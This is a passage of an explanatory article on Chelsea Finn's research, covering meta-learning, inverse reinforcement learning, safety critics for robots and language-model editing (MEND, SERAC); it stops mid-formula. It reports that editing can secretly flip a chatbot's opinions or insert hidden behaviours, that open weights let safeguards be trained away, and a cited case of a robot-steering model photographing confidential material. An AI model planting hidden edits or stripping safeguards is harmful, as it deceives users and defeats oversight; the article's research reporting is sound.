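# Chelsea Finn on learning from demonstrations, model editing and tamper-resistant models

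## Who Chelsea Finn is and what she has said about AI risk

Chelsea Finn is an American computer scientist who works on machine learning for robots. She is an assistant professor at Stanford University and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose AI models to control robots. Most of her papers are about getting robots to do more things in more places. A smaller part of her research bears on AI safety. It covers how a machine can infer from demonstrations what a person wants, how a robot can learn by trial and error without doing damage, how to correct a mistake in a trained language model, and how to release a model openly while making it hard to adapt for harmful uses. She did this work with co-authors, many of them students.

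Finn earned a bachelor's degree at MIT in 2014 and a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018, under the roboticists Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel. Her thesis, *Learning to Learn with Gradients*, won the ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award, a worldwide computer science prize. She was a research scientist at Google from 2018 to 2024, joined the Stanford faculty in 2019, and founded Physical Intelligence in 2024 with Levine and others. Her CV lists the company post as current. *Chelsea Finn*, a profile by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists both roles, while Stanford University's biography lists only the academic one. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), another co-founder, Karol Hausman, is the company's chief executive, so Finn does not make its decisions alone.

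### Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and meta-learning

A policy is the rule a robot uses to pick an action in each situation. In Finn's work it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot tries actions and gets a reward, which is a score for how well it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters towards behaviour that scored higher.

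Video games supply a score, but outside games, in a kitchen for example, a robot may have to learn what counts as success while it is also learning how to succeed. Finn dwells on this problem in *Andrew Ng and Chelsea Finn on AI and Robotics*, an undated conversation with the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng. People can help by providing examples of the finished job or full demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning then infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations, and guided cost learning, from Finn's doctoral years, is one such method. A more mundane problem is that someone, or the robot itself, has to reset everything after each failed attempt.

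Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. It matters most for foundation models, large models trained on broad data, because training one is expensive and adapting it is comparatively cheap. Finn's best-known work on language models is a fine-tuning method, Direct Preference Optimization (2023). It takes pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, without a separate reward model. Because adaptation is cheap, a laundry company can teach a robot model to fold shirts, but a stranger can also train the safeguards out of a model whose parameters are free to download.

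Meta-learning means training a model for how it will behave after further learning. Finn's standard example is a robot that has to work out how to open an unfamiliar pantry door in a few tries. Training from scratch on so few tries fails, so the robot's earlier training has to prepare it to learn from them. She told Ng that her thesis approach was "putting a learning problem inside another learning problem".

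The method she meant is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017. Write θ for the model's parameters and L_i(θ) for its loss on task i, a number that is large when the model does badly. One step of ordinary training on task i, with step size α, moves the parameters downhill:

θ_i′ = θ − α ∇L_i(θ)

Ordinary training on many tasks adjusts θ to reduce the sum of the losses L_i(θ). MAML adjusts θ to reduce the sum of L_i(θ_i′), the loss on each task *after* the step, measured on fresh examples from the same task. The starting point may be poor at every task, as long as one or a few steps make it good at any of them. MAML requires extra computation because the outer training loop has to calculate how changing the starting point would alter the result of the inner step, which involves second derivatives.

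In the paper's simplest test, each task is a sine curve with its own height and phase, and the network gets five or ten points from a new curve. A network trained in the ordinary way on all the curves at once adapts badly because it has learned from contradictory answers to the same input. The MAML network matches the shape of the new curve within a few steps, even in stretches where it had no points. The outer goal need not be fast learning of a useful skill. Later papers by Finn and her co-authors use the same nesting to train an editor for language models and to find starting points from which a model learns a harmful task slowly.

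### Public statements on danger, reliability and pace

Chklovski interviewed Finn for *An Interview with Chelsea Finn* while she was still a doctoral student. The dangers they discussed were ones robots might spare people. Finn wanted machines that could "perform dangerous jobs that we don't want humans to do". She also described how her robot at the time offered some transparency. It learned to predict video of what would happen if it pushed an object, and a person could watch the prediction to see why the robot had failed, for instance because the prediction showed one object splitting in two. Much of her other work lacks that advantage. She told Ng that a paper on networks that turn camera pixels directly into forces in a robot's joints was rejected twice, in part because roboticists disliked a black box they could not understand.

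Her most constant theme is that learned systems fail when conditions change. She told Ng that viewers of an impressive robot video should ask what happens if someone moves a block. She guessed that a robot might need data from 20 to 100 kitchens before it could press a microwave button in a new one, and perhaps thousands before it could make a bowl of cereal. She doubted that even tens of thousands would fully solve the problem. Her talks on this theme include "Principles for Tackling Distribution Shift" at University College London in February 2021 and "Neural Networks Make Stuff Up. What Should We Do About It?" at Harvard in February 2023. She also spoke in August 2021 at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a leading academic centre for AI safety, but her subject was automated feedback for students.

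Her fullest remarks on safety in robotics come from the No Priors podcast episode *The Robotics Revolution, with Physical Intelligence's Cofounder Chelsea Finn*, dated 20 March 2025. She was then on leave from Stanford to build the company, though still advising students. She argued that in most successful uses of machine learning, a person sees the output, such as a chatbot's answer or a recommendation, and can reject it. With robots, nobody checks a commanded arm position before the arm moves. Robotics therefore needs either jobs where mistakes are tolerable or ways for people and robots to work together, she said, and she called this a big challenge for deployment.

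Part of the company's answer was a system called Hi Robot. One model takes a request in plain language, such as a sandwich without pickles, and works out the next step. A second model turns that step into motor commands for roughly the next half second. The person can interrupt halfway through and tell the robot to leave out the tomatoes. This gives people useful control over the plan, but it does much less to prevent a bad grip or a collision, which is over before anyone can speak.

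In the same conversation, Finn said that a self-driving car has to handle every intersection and every pedestrian before it is useful, whereas many commercial robot jobs are narrower and carry less of a safety risk. That made her optimistic, but she would not give a date for commercially viable robots ("I have no idea") and acknowledged that the field might still be too early. Levine, by contrast, has given a median estimate of 2030 for robots that run a household entirely on their own, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*.

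Finn said on the podcast that "the biggest risk with this bet is that it won't work". She was explaining why competitors worried her less than the chance that no one would solve the problem, so she meant the biggest risk to the company's prospects, not the biggest danger of AI.

The line came at the end of Finn's answer about openness. Physical Intelligence had published model weights and technical details and had even given robot designs to hardware makers, which she said shocked some people. She said the company shares its work because the field is young and it wants the hardware and expertise to be ready when better models arrive, and because good researchers prefer employers who let them share their work. She did not mention misuse, although she had already co-written a paper on the potential misuse of openly released models. She was not asked about it on No Priors or in her interviews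 with Chklovski and Ng. None of the three interviews covers regulation, mass unemployment or loss of human control over AI, so they don't show what she thinks about those topics.

### The AI2050 fellowship

Finn's clearest formal tie to AI safety funding is a fellowship from AI2050, a programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences' *Chelsea Finn* lists her in the 2023 class of early career fellows, but her CV dates the award to 2024. The programme assigns each project to a "hard problem", and hers concerns AI's safety and security, robustness, performance and other shortcomings that could cause harm or erode public trust.

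The heading is broad, and this project concerns robustness. Models rely on correlations in their training data that fail elsewhere. A photo classifier, for example, might learn to treat green grass as a sign of a cow. People get over such errors quickly when a teacher corrects them. Finn hypothesized that a model could do the same if training combined the original data with a small amount of information aimed at its "misconceptions", and the project proposed a framework for seeking out that information. The one listed result is *Clarify* (2024), by Yoonho Lee, Finn and three colleagues, in which a person describes a pattern in a model's mistakes in ordinary words and the system uses the description to improve the model. The method depends on someone noticing the pattern, so it suits errors that show up in testing better than ones that first appear in use.

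### Physical Intelligence's releases and the money for safety

Physical Intelligence lets others use its models in two ways. The software and weights for π0, its first general model, and for π0.5 are on the code-sharing site GitHub, so anyone can download, retrain and run them without the company being able to monitor their use. Since 13 October 2026, its newest models have been available through a hosted service, which *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced as a beta. A developer uploads data, the company fine-tunes the model on its own computers, and the developer's robot sends observations to a company server, which returns actions.

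Hosting a model gives a company much more control over misuse than releasing the weights. A host can inspect the training data, refuse a customer or withdraw a model, but none of this is possible once the weights are public. Physical Intelligence argues for its hosted service on other grounds, saying that it spares developers the cost of running their own infrastructure and that wide use helps the company learn where its models fall short.

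The robots already do heavier work than laundry. Actor, one of the partners in the announcement, has a wheel loader that scoops material into a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah with no operator in the machine. Finn's remark about lower safety risk covered many robot jobs but not all. A work site, unlike a street, can keep bystanders out, but a loader can still kill someone. Finn also co-authored *SRT-H*, a 2025 paper on robotic surgery. According to the abstract on her Stanford University profile, a robot carried out steps of a gallbladder removal, without human intervention, on eight organs outside the body and succeeded on all eight. That result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 30 per cent, so it shows that the procedure is feasible but not how reliable it is.

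Investors are betting that such systems will spread. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, up from $11.5 billion earlier in the year.

*The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a mid-2026 white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, compares sums like these with funding for safety. It counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies building AI models for robots, including Physical Intelligence, and says that, to the institute's knowledge, dedicated funding for the safety of those models "rounds to zero". The institute is a new nonprofit that was asking for donations, and its comparison is rough. The total includes companies that also build robot bodies and one for which robotics is only one of several uses, while the zero excludes whatever companies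 routinely spend on reliability. But correcting for these problems would not close the gap. Even if the institute had overlooked $50 million in safety funding, the ratio would still be more than 370 to 1.

The Physical AI Safety Institute worries about a model that passes its tests and then does harm in use, because someone has hijacked or retrained it or because its goals are wrong. Its argument does not depend on robots being unreliable. Published success rates of 80 to 90 per cent are too low for the home, and the institute reasons that developers will have to improve them to sell robots at all. Unlike a chatbot, a robot with a harmful aim does not have to persuade a person to act. Safeguards built for chatbots also may not work on robots. The white paper cites an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, was steering a robot and photographed confidential material when a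 user asked, though the same model refuses to give away a user's secrets in text.

The institute acknowledges that robotics has a rich safety literature, but says nearly all of it concerns narrow systems with a definable hazard, such as a factory arm that must not hit anyone who enters its workspace. Finn's work on safety critics, which estimate how likely an action is to lead to failure later, also depends on someone defining failure, which is manageable for a robot with one job but much harder for one that takes any instruction in any home.

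Where the model runs may matter as much as how it was trained. The white paper predicts that developers will move computation onto the robot to avoid delays and dropped connections. It warns that this would make models harder to protect against hacking and against retraining that removes their safeguards. Most of the applications in the October announcement ran on Physical Intelligence's servers, and the company reports that some had trouble with network connectivity.

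## Teaching robots a goal from demonstrations and keeping them from damage

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, wanted a robot to slide a plate gently into a slot of a dish rack. They tried writing a cost function by hand, a formula that gives better behaviour a lower score, but the robot learned a fast, overly aggressive motion and cracked a plate during training. A person can show what "gently" means in a few seconds but will struggle to put it into a formula. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses such demonstrations to infer a reward or, in this case, a cost.

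### How guided cost learning infers a cost

The method rests on a model of the demonstrator. Call a whole run of the task, with every state and action in it, a trajectory τ, and let c(τ) be its total cost. The model assumes that the demonstrator produces trajectories with probability

p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

The lowest-cost trajectory is the most likely, and each extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely, so the model allows for small mistakes. Learning means choosing the cost function c, here a small neural network, to make the actual demonstrations as probable as possible.

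Z, the partition function, is the integral of exp(−c(τ)) over every trajectory the robot could follow. It makes the probabilities add up to one. Without it, the algorithm could explain the demonstrations by giving every trajectory a low cost. Z is very hard to compute. The robot's arm had seven joints and each run lasted 100 time steps, so even with only ten possible torques per joint there would be 10^700 sequences of actions. Earlier researchers had computed Z exactly for small problems, but they needed to know in advance how the world responds to each action, which nobody knows for a plate scraping against a rack.

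Guided cost learning estimates Z from trajectories that the robot records while running its current policy, which at first roughly follows the average demonstration. The algorithm gives each recorded trajectory the weight exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ), where q(τ) is the probability density with which the policy generates it. Dividing by q stops a trajectory from counting for more just because the policy favours it. The algorithm then lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the recorded trajectories in proportion to their weights. It improves the policy a little under the new cost, and the robot collects more trajectories.

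Write L for the negative log-probability of the demonstrations. Its gradient is

∇L = (average of ∇c over the demonstrations) − Σ_j w_j ∇c(τ_j)

where the weights w_j sum to one. Suppose the robot has recorded two trajectories with costs 1 and 3, and the policy was equally likely to produce either. Their weights are proportional to exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 and exp(−3) ≈ 0.05, which gives 0.88 and 0.12 after normalising. If each trajectory's cost could move independently, a step of size 0.1 with a single demonstration would lower the demonstration's cost by 0.1. It would raise the first sample's cost from 1 to about 1.09 and the second's from 3 to about 3.01. Most of the correction goes to the sample that the current cost function makes too attractive. Once the samples resemble the demonstrations, the two terms cancel and the cost stops changing.

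Many earlier IRL algorithms had to solve the whole control problem again for every candidate cost function. Guided cost learning updates the cost function between small policy improvements and uses the improving policy to generate the samples that matter most for estimating Z. If the cost function mistakenly assigns too low a cost to dropping the plate from a height, the policy drifts towards dropping it, the drops appear among the samples, and the next update raises their cost. The earlier methods that the team tested in simulation drew all their samples from one fixed distribution, and adding more samples generally did not improve their results.

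### Tests on a real robot and the ambiguity of goals

The team tested the method on a PR2 research robot with two tasks, placing a plate in a slot and pouring almonds from one cup into another. People first demonstrated each task by guiding the robot's arm by hand. The main text gives 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, but the appendix lists 20 for the plates and 30 for pouring. Placing a plate counted as a success if it ended up unbroken in the correct slot. Guided cost learning succeeded 100 per cent of the time, and an earlier method, relative entropy IRL, never did. The pouring score was the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, which was 84.7 per cent for guided cost learning and 10 per cent for relative entropy IRL.

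The researchers also used the finished cost functions to train policies from scratch. The plate task stayed at 100 per cent, but pouring fell to 34 per cent.

The 84.7 per cent came from a policy that had trained on the new cup position while the algorithm was still adjusting the cost. The policy and cost worked together at that position, but the cost function alone did not describe the goal of getting the almonds into the cup well enough for a new policy to learn the task. Finn and colleagues concluded that for complex motions the learned costs explain the demonstrations only locally, and that a user can keep the policy and discard the cost. That is enough for a user who only wants almonds poured, but it is a setback for recovering what a person wants, because the cost function is the part that should specify the goal in new situations. The plate result is also weaker evidence than it looks,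 because the researchers gave the cost network the gripper's position relative to the target slot, which already specified where the goal was. In the pouring task, the network could locate the cup only through features extracted from camera images.

Better training would not remove the problem entirely, because, in the paper's words, "many costs induce the same behavior". Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as adding 5 to the cost of every trajectory, which Z cancels out. But a cost for spilling almonds and a cost for straying from the demonstrator's usual arm movements could fit the same demonstrations equally well, yet lead to different behaviour once someone moves the cup. The team narrowed the choice with two extra penalties, which favoured costs that change smoothly over time and costs that fall steadily during a demonstration. Both helped, but they come from the researchers' assumptions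 about the task rather than from the demonstrator. When the team tried to learn a cost directly from image pixels, the problem was "too underdetermined to succeed".

The algorithm also models a demonstrator's mistakes as random noise around near-optimal behaviour. If a person makes the same mistake every time, the algorithm cannot distinguish it from a preference.

### The link to generative adversarial networks, and how preferences remove Z

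Later in 2016, Finn, Christiano and colleagues proved in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that guided cost learning is equivalent to a type of generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator produces samples, such as images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real.

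For a generator with density q, the best possible discriminator is D = p / (p + q), where p is the density of the real data. The paper replaces the unknown p with the IRL model of the demonstrator:

D(τ) = (exp(−c(τ))/Z) / (exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ))

Only the cost c and the normalizing constant Z are left to learn. The discriminator's loss is the average of −log D over the demonstrations plus the average of −log(1 − D) over the generator's samples. Setting the loss's derivative with respect to Z to zero gives the importance-weighted estimate of Z from guided cost learning, with demonstrations mixed into the samples. With that Z, the loss's derivative with respect to the cost's parameters is the IRL gradient.

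The generator's loss is the average of log(1 − D) − log D over its own samples. Since (1 − D)/D equals q(τ) · Z / exp(−c(τ)), the loss works out as

E_q[c(τ)] + E_q[log q(τ)] + log Z

The middle term is minus the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied the policy's behaviour is, and log Z is constant with respect to the generator. The generator therefore minimises cost minus entropy, as the policy does in guided cost learning. The generator is the policy, and the discriminator contains the cost function.

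The proof requires a generator with a computable density q(τ). The PR2's controller assigned a probability density to every action, but an ordinary image GAN turns random noise into a picture, with no easy way to calculate how likely that picture was. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced the same year, leaves q out of the discriminator. Finn and colleagues point out that the cost then stays implicit in the discriminator and can't be recovered, so users keep only a policy, which can imitate a person well but gives them no goal to inspect.

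Z came up again in Finn's work on language models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wrote the reward r for an answer y to a prompt x in terms of the model π that would be optimal for that reward and the model π_ref from which training starts:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Here β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. In the standard model of human preferences, the choice between two answers to the same prompt depends only on the difference in their rewards, so Z(x) cancels and training needs no estimate of it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the method as a simpler and more stable alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate reward model and then optimises the language model against it. The rewards remain ambiguous, but part of the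 ambiguity is harmless because two rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone lead to the same preferences and the same best model.

### Safety critics

A perfect cost function would not make training safe. A robot that learns by trial and error has to try things, and some of them break plates. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, with Finn as the last author, addressed this with a safety critic, a second network alongside the policy. For a state s and an action a, it learns to estimate the risk of failure as

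Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where I(s) is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. People only have to define what counts as a failure, such as a robot on its side or an object on the floor. They don't have to list the movements that lead there, because training passes the warning backwards from each failure to the actions before it.

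The factor γ is below 1, so distant failures count for less. By default the team set γ to 0.7 and rejected actions that scored above 0.1. With those settings, an action certain to lead to a fall in seven steps scores only about 0.08 and is allowed. The critic is therefore useful against immediate danger but much less so against trouble that builds slowly.

Training starts on a task where failure is tolerable, perhaps in simulation, at low speed or with a person standing by. A simulated four-legged robot, for example, first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second before the team raised the target to 0.4. The first stage has to include falls for the critic to learn from. But if the robot acts too recklessly, falls follow even its careful actions, and the critic learns to overestimate their risk. The team therefore used the partly trained critic to filter the robot's actions while collecting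 the critic's training data. They also favoured actions just under the risk limit, because these are the most informative about where the limit should lie.

On the new task, the policy proposes several actions, and the system discards any that the critic scores above the limit. It chooses among the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If every proposed action is too risky, it takes the least risky one. Training also penalizes the policy for proposing risky actions, so its proposals gradually need less filtering.

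The team tested the method on three simulated tasks. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the learner fell in 1 per cent of the time. Raising the risk limit from 0.05 to 0.2 made it cross the bridge instead of taking the long way round. A four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5 per cent of the time, and about three times as often without the critic. A five-fingered hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but ordinary reinforcement learning was better at rotating it by the end.

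Srinivasan and colleagues also proved that the filter keeps the discounted risk of failure below the chosen limit throughout training. The proof assumes that the critic's estimates are exact, that its training data cover every state and action the robot later meets, and that a safe action always exists. The coverage assumption will fail almost at once for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. The researchers named unfamiliar inputs to the critic as a problem for future work.

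*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, including Srinivasan and Finn, 2020) kept the critic but changed what happens when it predicts danger. A separate recovery policy, trained only to reduce risk, takes over until the danger has passed, so the task policy can focus on the task. In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to safety violations was 2 to 20 times higher than that of the next best of five earlier methods, one of which was the filter from *Learning to be Safe*. On a physical surgical research robot steering around obstacles, the ratio was 3 times higher, though over only three training runs per method. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, which means the critic had predicted the danger but the robot still failed to get out of it.

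### Learning from failure, and robots that do many jobs

Recovery RL also needs examples of failure, which were collected on purpose, for instance by steering simulated robots into walls. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) did the same with a real robot arm in *Failure-Aware RL*. For each of three tasks, a person spent 30 to 60 minutes remotely guiding the arm through successes, failures and recoveries. Over the next 50 training episodes per task, the arm had on average 73.1 per cent fewer failures requiring human intervention than in the same training without these protections. Their critic uses a learned model to predict the next few steps in detail. Replacing it with Recovery RL's simpler critic in simulation increased failures by 14 to 92 per cent, depending on the task. Staging failures works well for a ball that rolls out of bounds, but it is much less practical for a burn or a crushed hand,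 and it can't cover failures nobody has thought of.

Preventing damage is harder still with robot models that follow spoken or written instructions. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested several of these models in simulation, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which Finn co-authored. On one standard set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 88.0 per cent of episodes, but only 70.5 per cent were free of violations such as knocking other objects aside or pressing too hard. Bolla then trained safety critics to predict which of the model's proposed actions would cause a violation. The critics scored up to 0.864 at telling dangerous moments from safe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.551 to 0.560 at ranking 16 possible actions from the same moment. A critic that never saw the proposed action detected danger as well as the best of the others.

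This is a problem for a filter that has to pick the safe action out of several. But it is only one researcher's result, and fewer than 4 per cent of the critics' training examples contained both safe and unsafe options, so better data might help. Recovery RL's approach of switching to a different behaviour when there is danger looks more promising. With the simulator as a perfect predictor, Bolla's full filter raised the violation-free share from 70.5 to 94.0 per cent. A simpler version, which only tried two fallback movements that lift the arm when the model's first choice looked unsafe, came within 3.5 points of that. But a real kitchen has no perfect simulator, and even in Bolla's tests the full check took 5 to 8 seconds at dangerous moments, when the robot had a quarter of a second.

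*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) avoids that delay by using the critic only during training. The policy trains only on the task when the critic rates the situation as safe, and only on returning to safety otherwise. Across five navigation and manipulation tasks, this cut the accumulated safety cost by an average of 57 per cent compared with SafeVLA, an earlier method, and raised the success rate by 0.13. After training, the robot runs without a filter, so its safety depends on how well its training carries over to new situations.

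More demonstrations alone are unlikely to be enough. In tests of instruction-following robot models, *MANIGUARD* (2026) found that 6 to 21 per cent of successful runs broke a safety rule on the way to the goal. Training on demonstrations with safety annotations helped, but adding more of them did not eliminate the violations. As an alternative, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a critic that takes the safety constraint as a written instruction, so a user can change it without training a new critic. The critic reduced violations in picking up objects, wiping tables and stacking blocks. It carried over only partly to constraints it had not seen, even though these were of the same general kinds as those in its training.

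## Correcting a trained model: MEND and SERAC

Developers of a language model often learn of a mistake only after release, when retraining is expensive. Model editing is meant to change a trained model's answers on one matter without changing the rest of its behaviour. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), by Mitchell, Lin, Finn and two others, gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that still names Theresa May as the UK's prime minister. A successful edit makes it answer "Boris Johnson" to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" The edit should also change its answer to rephrasings such as "Who is the UK PM?" but not to unrelated questions, such as which team Messi plays for.

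Edit success is the model's average accuracy on the edited question and its rephrasings. Drawdown is the performance lost on unrelated inputs. The team measured drawdown as the fall in accuracy for question answering and as the rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) for text generation.

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on the corrected answer. But a single example doesn't show which other questions the correction should affect. Training can reach the same low loss by teaching the model who the prime minister is, by teaching it to respond to that exact wording, or by making "Boris Johnson" a more likely answer to many questions. On GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuning had an edit success of only 0.55 and raised perplexity by 0.195. Adding a penalty for changing other outputs reduced the perplexity increase to 0.026, but edit success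 fell to 0.40. The penalty also requires the original training data for every edit.

### How MEND turns a gradient into an edit

MEND, short for Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition, starts from the same gradient as fine-tuning and learns to improve it. Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector u by a matrix of weights W. For one token (a word or piece of a word), the gradient of the loss L is

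∇_W L = δuᵀ

where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The entry in row i and column j is just δ_i times u_j, so two vectors contain everything in the matrix. In a layer of width 10,000, the matrix has 100 million entries, but MEND takes in only the 20,000 numbers in u and δ. Without this shortcut, even a simple linear editor that produced updates of the same form would need two trillion parameters.

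A small neural network transforms u and δ into two new vectors of the same lengths, ũ and δ̃. Their product gives the weight change:

W̃ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ

Here α is a step size that MEND learns for each layer. MEND computes an update for each token in the question and answer, then adds the updates together. Before training, the small network returns its inputs unchanged, so MEND starts out as ordinary fine-tuning. When the team started from random values instead, edit success on a small text generator fell from 0.86 to 0.27.

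Training requires a set of sample edits. Each has a question and its new answer, a rephrased question x_e′ with its answer y_e′, and an unrelated input x_loc. If p is the original model and p̃ the edited one, the two losses are

L_e = −log p̃(y_e′ | x_e′)

L_loc = KL(p(· | x_loc) ‖ p̃(· | x_loc))

L_e is small when the edited model gives the new answer to the rephrased question. L_loc is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when the edit leaves the response to the unrelated input unchanged. Training minimises 0.1 L_e + L_loc. Like MAML, MEND calculates the loss after an update, but it adjusts only the editor, not the language model, so it avoids MAML's second derivatives. The team could train an editor for a model with over 10 billion parameters on a single graphics processor in less than a day.

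### MEND's results and its mistakes

On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, MEND's edit success was 0.88, against 0.80 for fine-tuning, and perplexity rose by 0.031 with MEND and 0.125 with fine-tuning. The model had to continue a Wikipedia passage with ten specified tokens, which is quite different from correcting a fact, and the "rephrasing" was the same passage with part of its beginning cut off. T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, was tested on factual questions. MEND scored 0.89 and fine-tuning 0.87, with almost no loss of accuracy for either. MEND's lead was much larger on the smaller T5-XL, at 0.88 to 0.58.

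To make several edits at once, MEND adds up their separate weight changes. On BART-base, a question-answering model with 139 million parameters, edit success fell from 0.98 for one edit to 0.89 for 25 and 0.67 for 125. Drawdown rose only from 0.002 to 0.012, so the edits interfered with one another much more than with the model's other knowledge.

Individual examples show that MEND's edits could also change answers they should have left alone. After an edit about which company makes the Astra, a T5 model correctly answered Opel. It still named the right makers for the Mustang and the Model S, but it attributed Ford's F-150 and Volkswagen's Golf to Opel as well. After another edit corrected the name of Mexico's president, the model gave the same name for the vice-president. Mitchell and colleagues attributed such errors to the unrelated inputs in MEND's training, which were too easy to tell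 apart from the edit. They also pointed out that rephrased questions do not test whether a model can use a new fact, for instance to answer "Is Boris Johnson a private citizen?"

### SERAC keeps edits outside the model

The same five researchers tried a different approach the following year. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) argued that gradients contain too little information about which questions an edit should affect. They used the term "edit scope" for the set of inputs whose correct answer is changed by the edit. "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" is in the scope of the prime minister edit, although its answer is not "Boris Johnson". Other questions, like the one about Mexico's vice-president, look similar to the edit but fall outside its scope.

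Their system, SERAC, does not change the original model, which they call the base model. It stores each edit as text in a memory. A scope classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a separate counterfactual model answers the question with that edit in front of it. Otherwise the base model answers as usual. In symbols, for a question x and the best-matching edit z,

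answer = h(z, x) if g(z, x) ≥ 0.5, and f(x) otherwise

where g is the classifier, h the counterfactual model and f the base model.

Suppose the memory contains "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". A user asks whether it is true that Theresa May is the UK's prime minister, and the classifier gives a probability of, say, 0.9. The counterfactual model receives the stored edit and the question, and answers "false". If the next question is about Messi's team, the classifier gives 0.02, and the base model answers as it would without SERAC.

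The team trained the classifier to tell whether a question is in an edit's scope, and the counterfactual model to answer in-scope questions correctly given the edit. They compared SERAC with MEND and other methods on four tests, applying ten edits at once in the first three and five in the last. QA uses rephrased questions. QA-hard adds questions whose answers follow from the edit, along with similar-looking questions outside its scope. FC tests updating a fact-checking model with new evidence, and ConvSent tests changing a chatbot's opinion of a topic.

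| Test | MEND edit success | MEND drawdown | SERAC edit success | SERAC drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA | 0.823 | 0.187 | 0.986 | 0.009 |
| QA-hard | 0.478 | 0.255 | 0.913 | 0.028 |
| FC | 0.598 | 0.021 | 0.877 | 0.051 |
| ConvSent | 0.494 | 2.149 | 0.991 | 0 |

Drawdown here is the share of out-of-scope answers that changed, except in ConvSent, where it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and can exceed 1. Scores on the easy QA test are a poor guide to scores on QA-hard. A simple lookup method, which returned a stored answer whenever a question resembled an edited one, scored 0.944 on QA but only 0.515 on QA-hard.

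Most of SERAC's errors came from the classifier. On QA-hard it recognised 98.5 per cent of the easy in-scope questions but 85.5 per cent of the hard ones. On FC it correctly rejected only 70.6 per cent of the hard out-of-scope claims, perhaps because statements that differ only in a number, such as a death toll of 105,000 or 111,000, are difficult to tell apart. Wrongly rejecting an input leaves the old mistake in place, but wrongly accepting one is often worse, because the counterfactual model answered at most 12 per cent of out-of-scope questions correctly on QA-hard.

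SERAC added little memory use or delay when the base model was large. In question answering, memory use rose from 2.96 to 3.47 gigabytes, and an out-of-scope question took 92 milliseconds instead of 87. In-scope questions took only 31 milliseconds because the counterfactual model was much smaller than the base model. For the small fact-checker, memory use and response time both more than doubled. Each edit takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a million would take up about 3 gigabytes. One trained SERAC editor worked on T5 models of different sizes, whereas MEND has to be retrained for each model.

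The base model still holds the old knowledge, however. This makes mistaken edits easy to undo, but anyone with a copy of the base model can run it without SERAC and get the old answers.

### Who gets to edit opinions

In one ConvSent example, the team asked BlenderBot, a small chatbot, what it thought of vaccines, and its answers were mostly hostile. After they added a single instruction to SERAC's memory, with "vaccines" as the topic and "positive" as the sentiment, the answers became favourable. One began "they're great! i don't know if i've ever had one". The instruction contained no facts about vaccines, and the topic was absent from the editor's training data.

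The same method made BlenderBot negative about bananas, and it does not distinguish public health advice from propaganda. Mitchell and colleagues warned that oppressive governments could require companies to edit chatbots in this way, and that an adversary could attach a ready-made editor to a newly released open model. They had already raised the possibility in the MEND paper that a model's maintainers might use editing to insert hidden behaviours. SERAC's edits are much easier to inspect than changes to millions of weights, because an auditor with access to its memory can read them as text. But the chatbot's users cannot see the edits in either case, so the protection depends on who may write to the memory and whether anyone else can check it.

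### What later tests found

The next popular methods went back to changing weights. ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), both by Kevin Meng and colleagues, treat certain layers as memories that map a key, such as the internal representation of "United States", to a value from which the model produces a fact. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the main methods as versions of one problem, which is to find the weight change Δ that minimises

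λ₁‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

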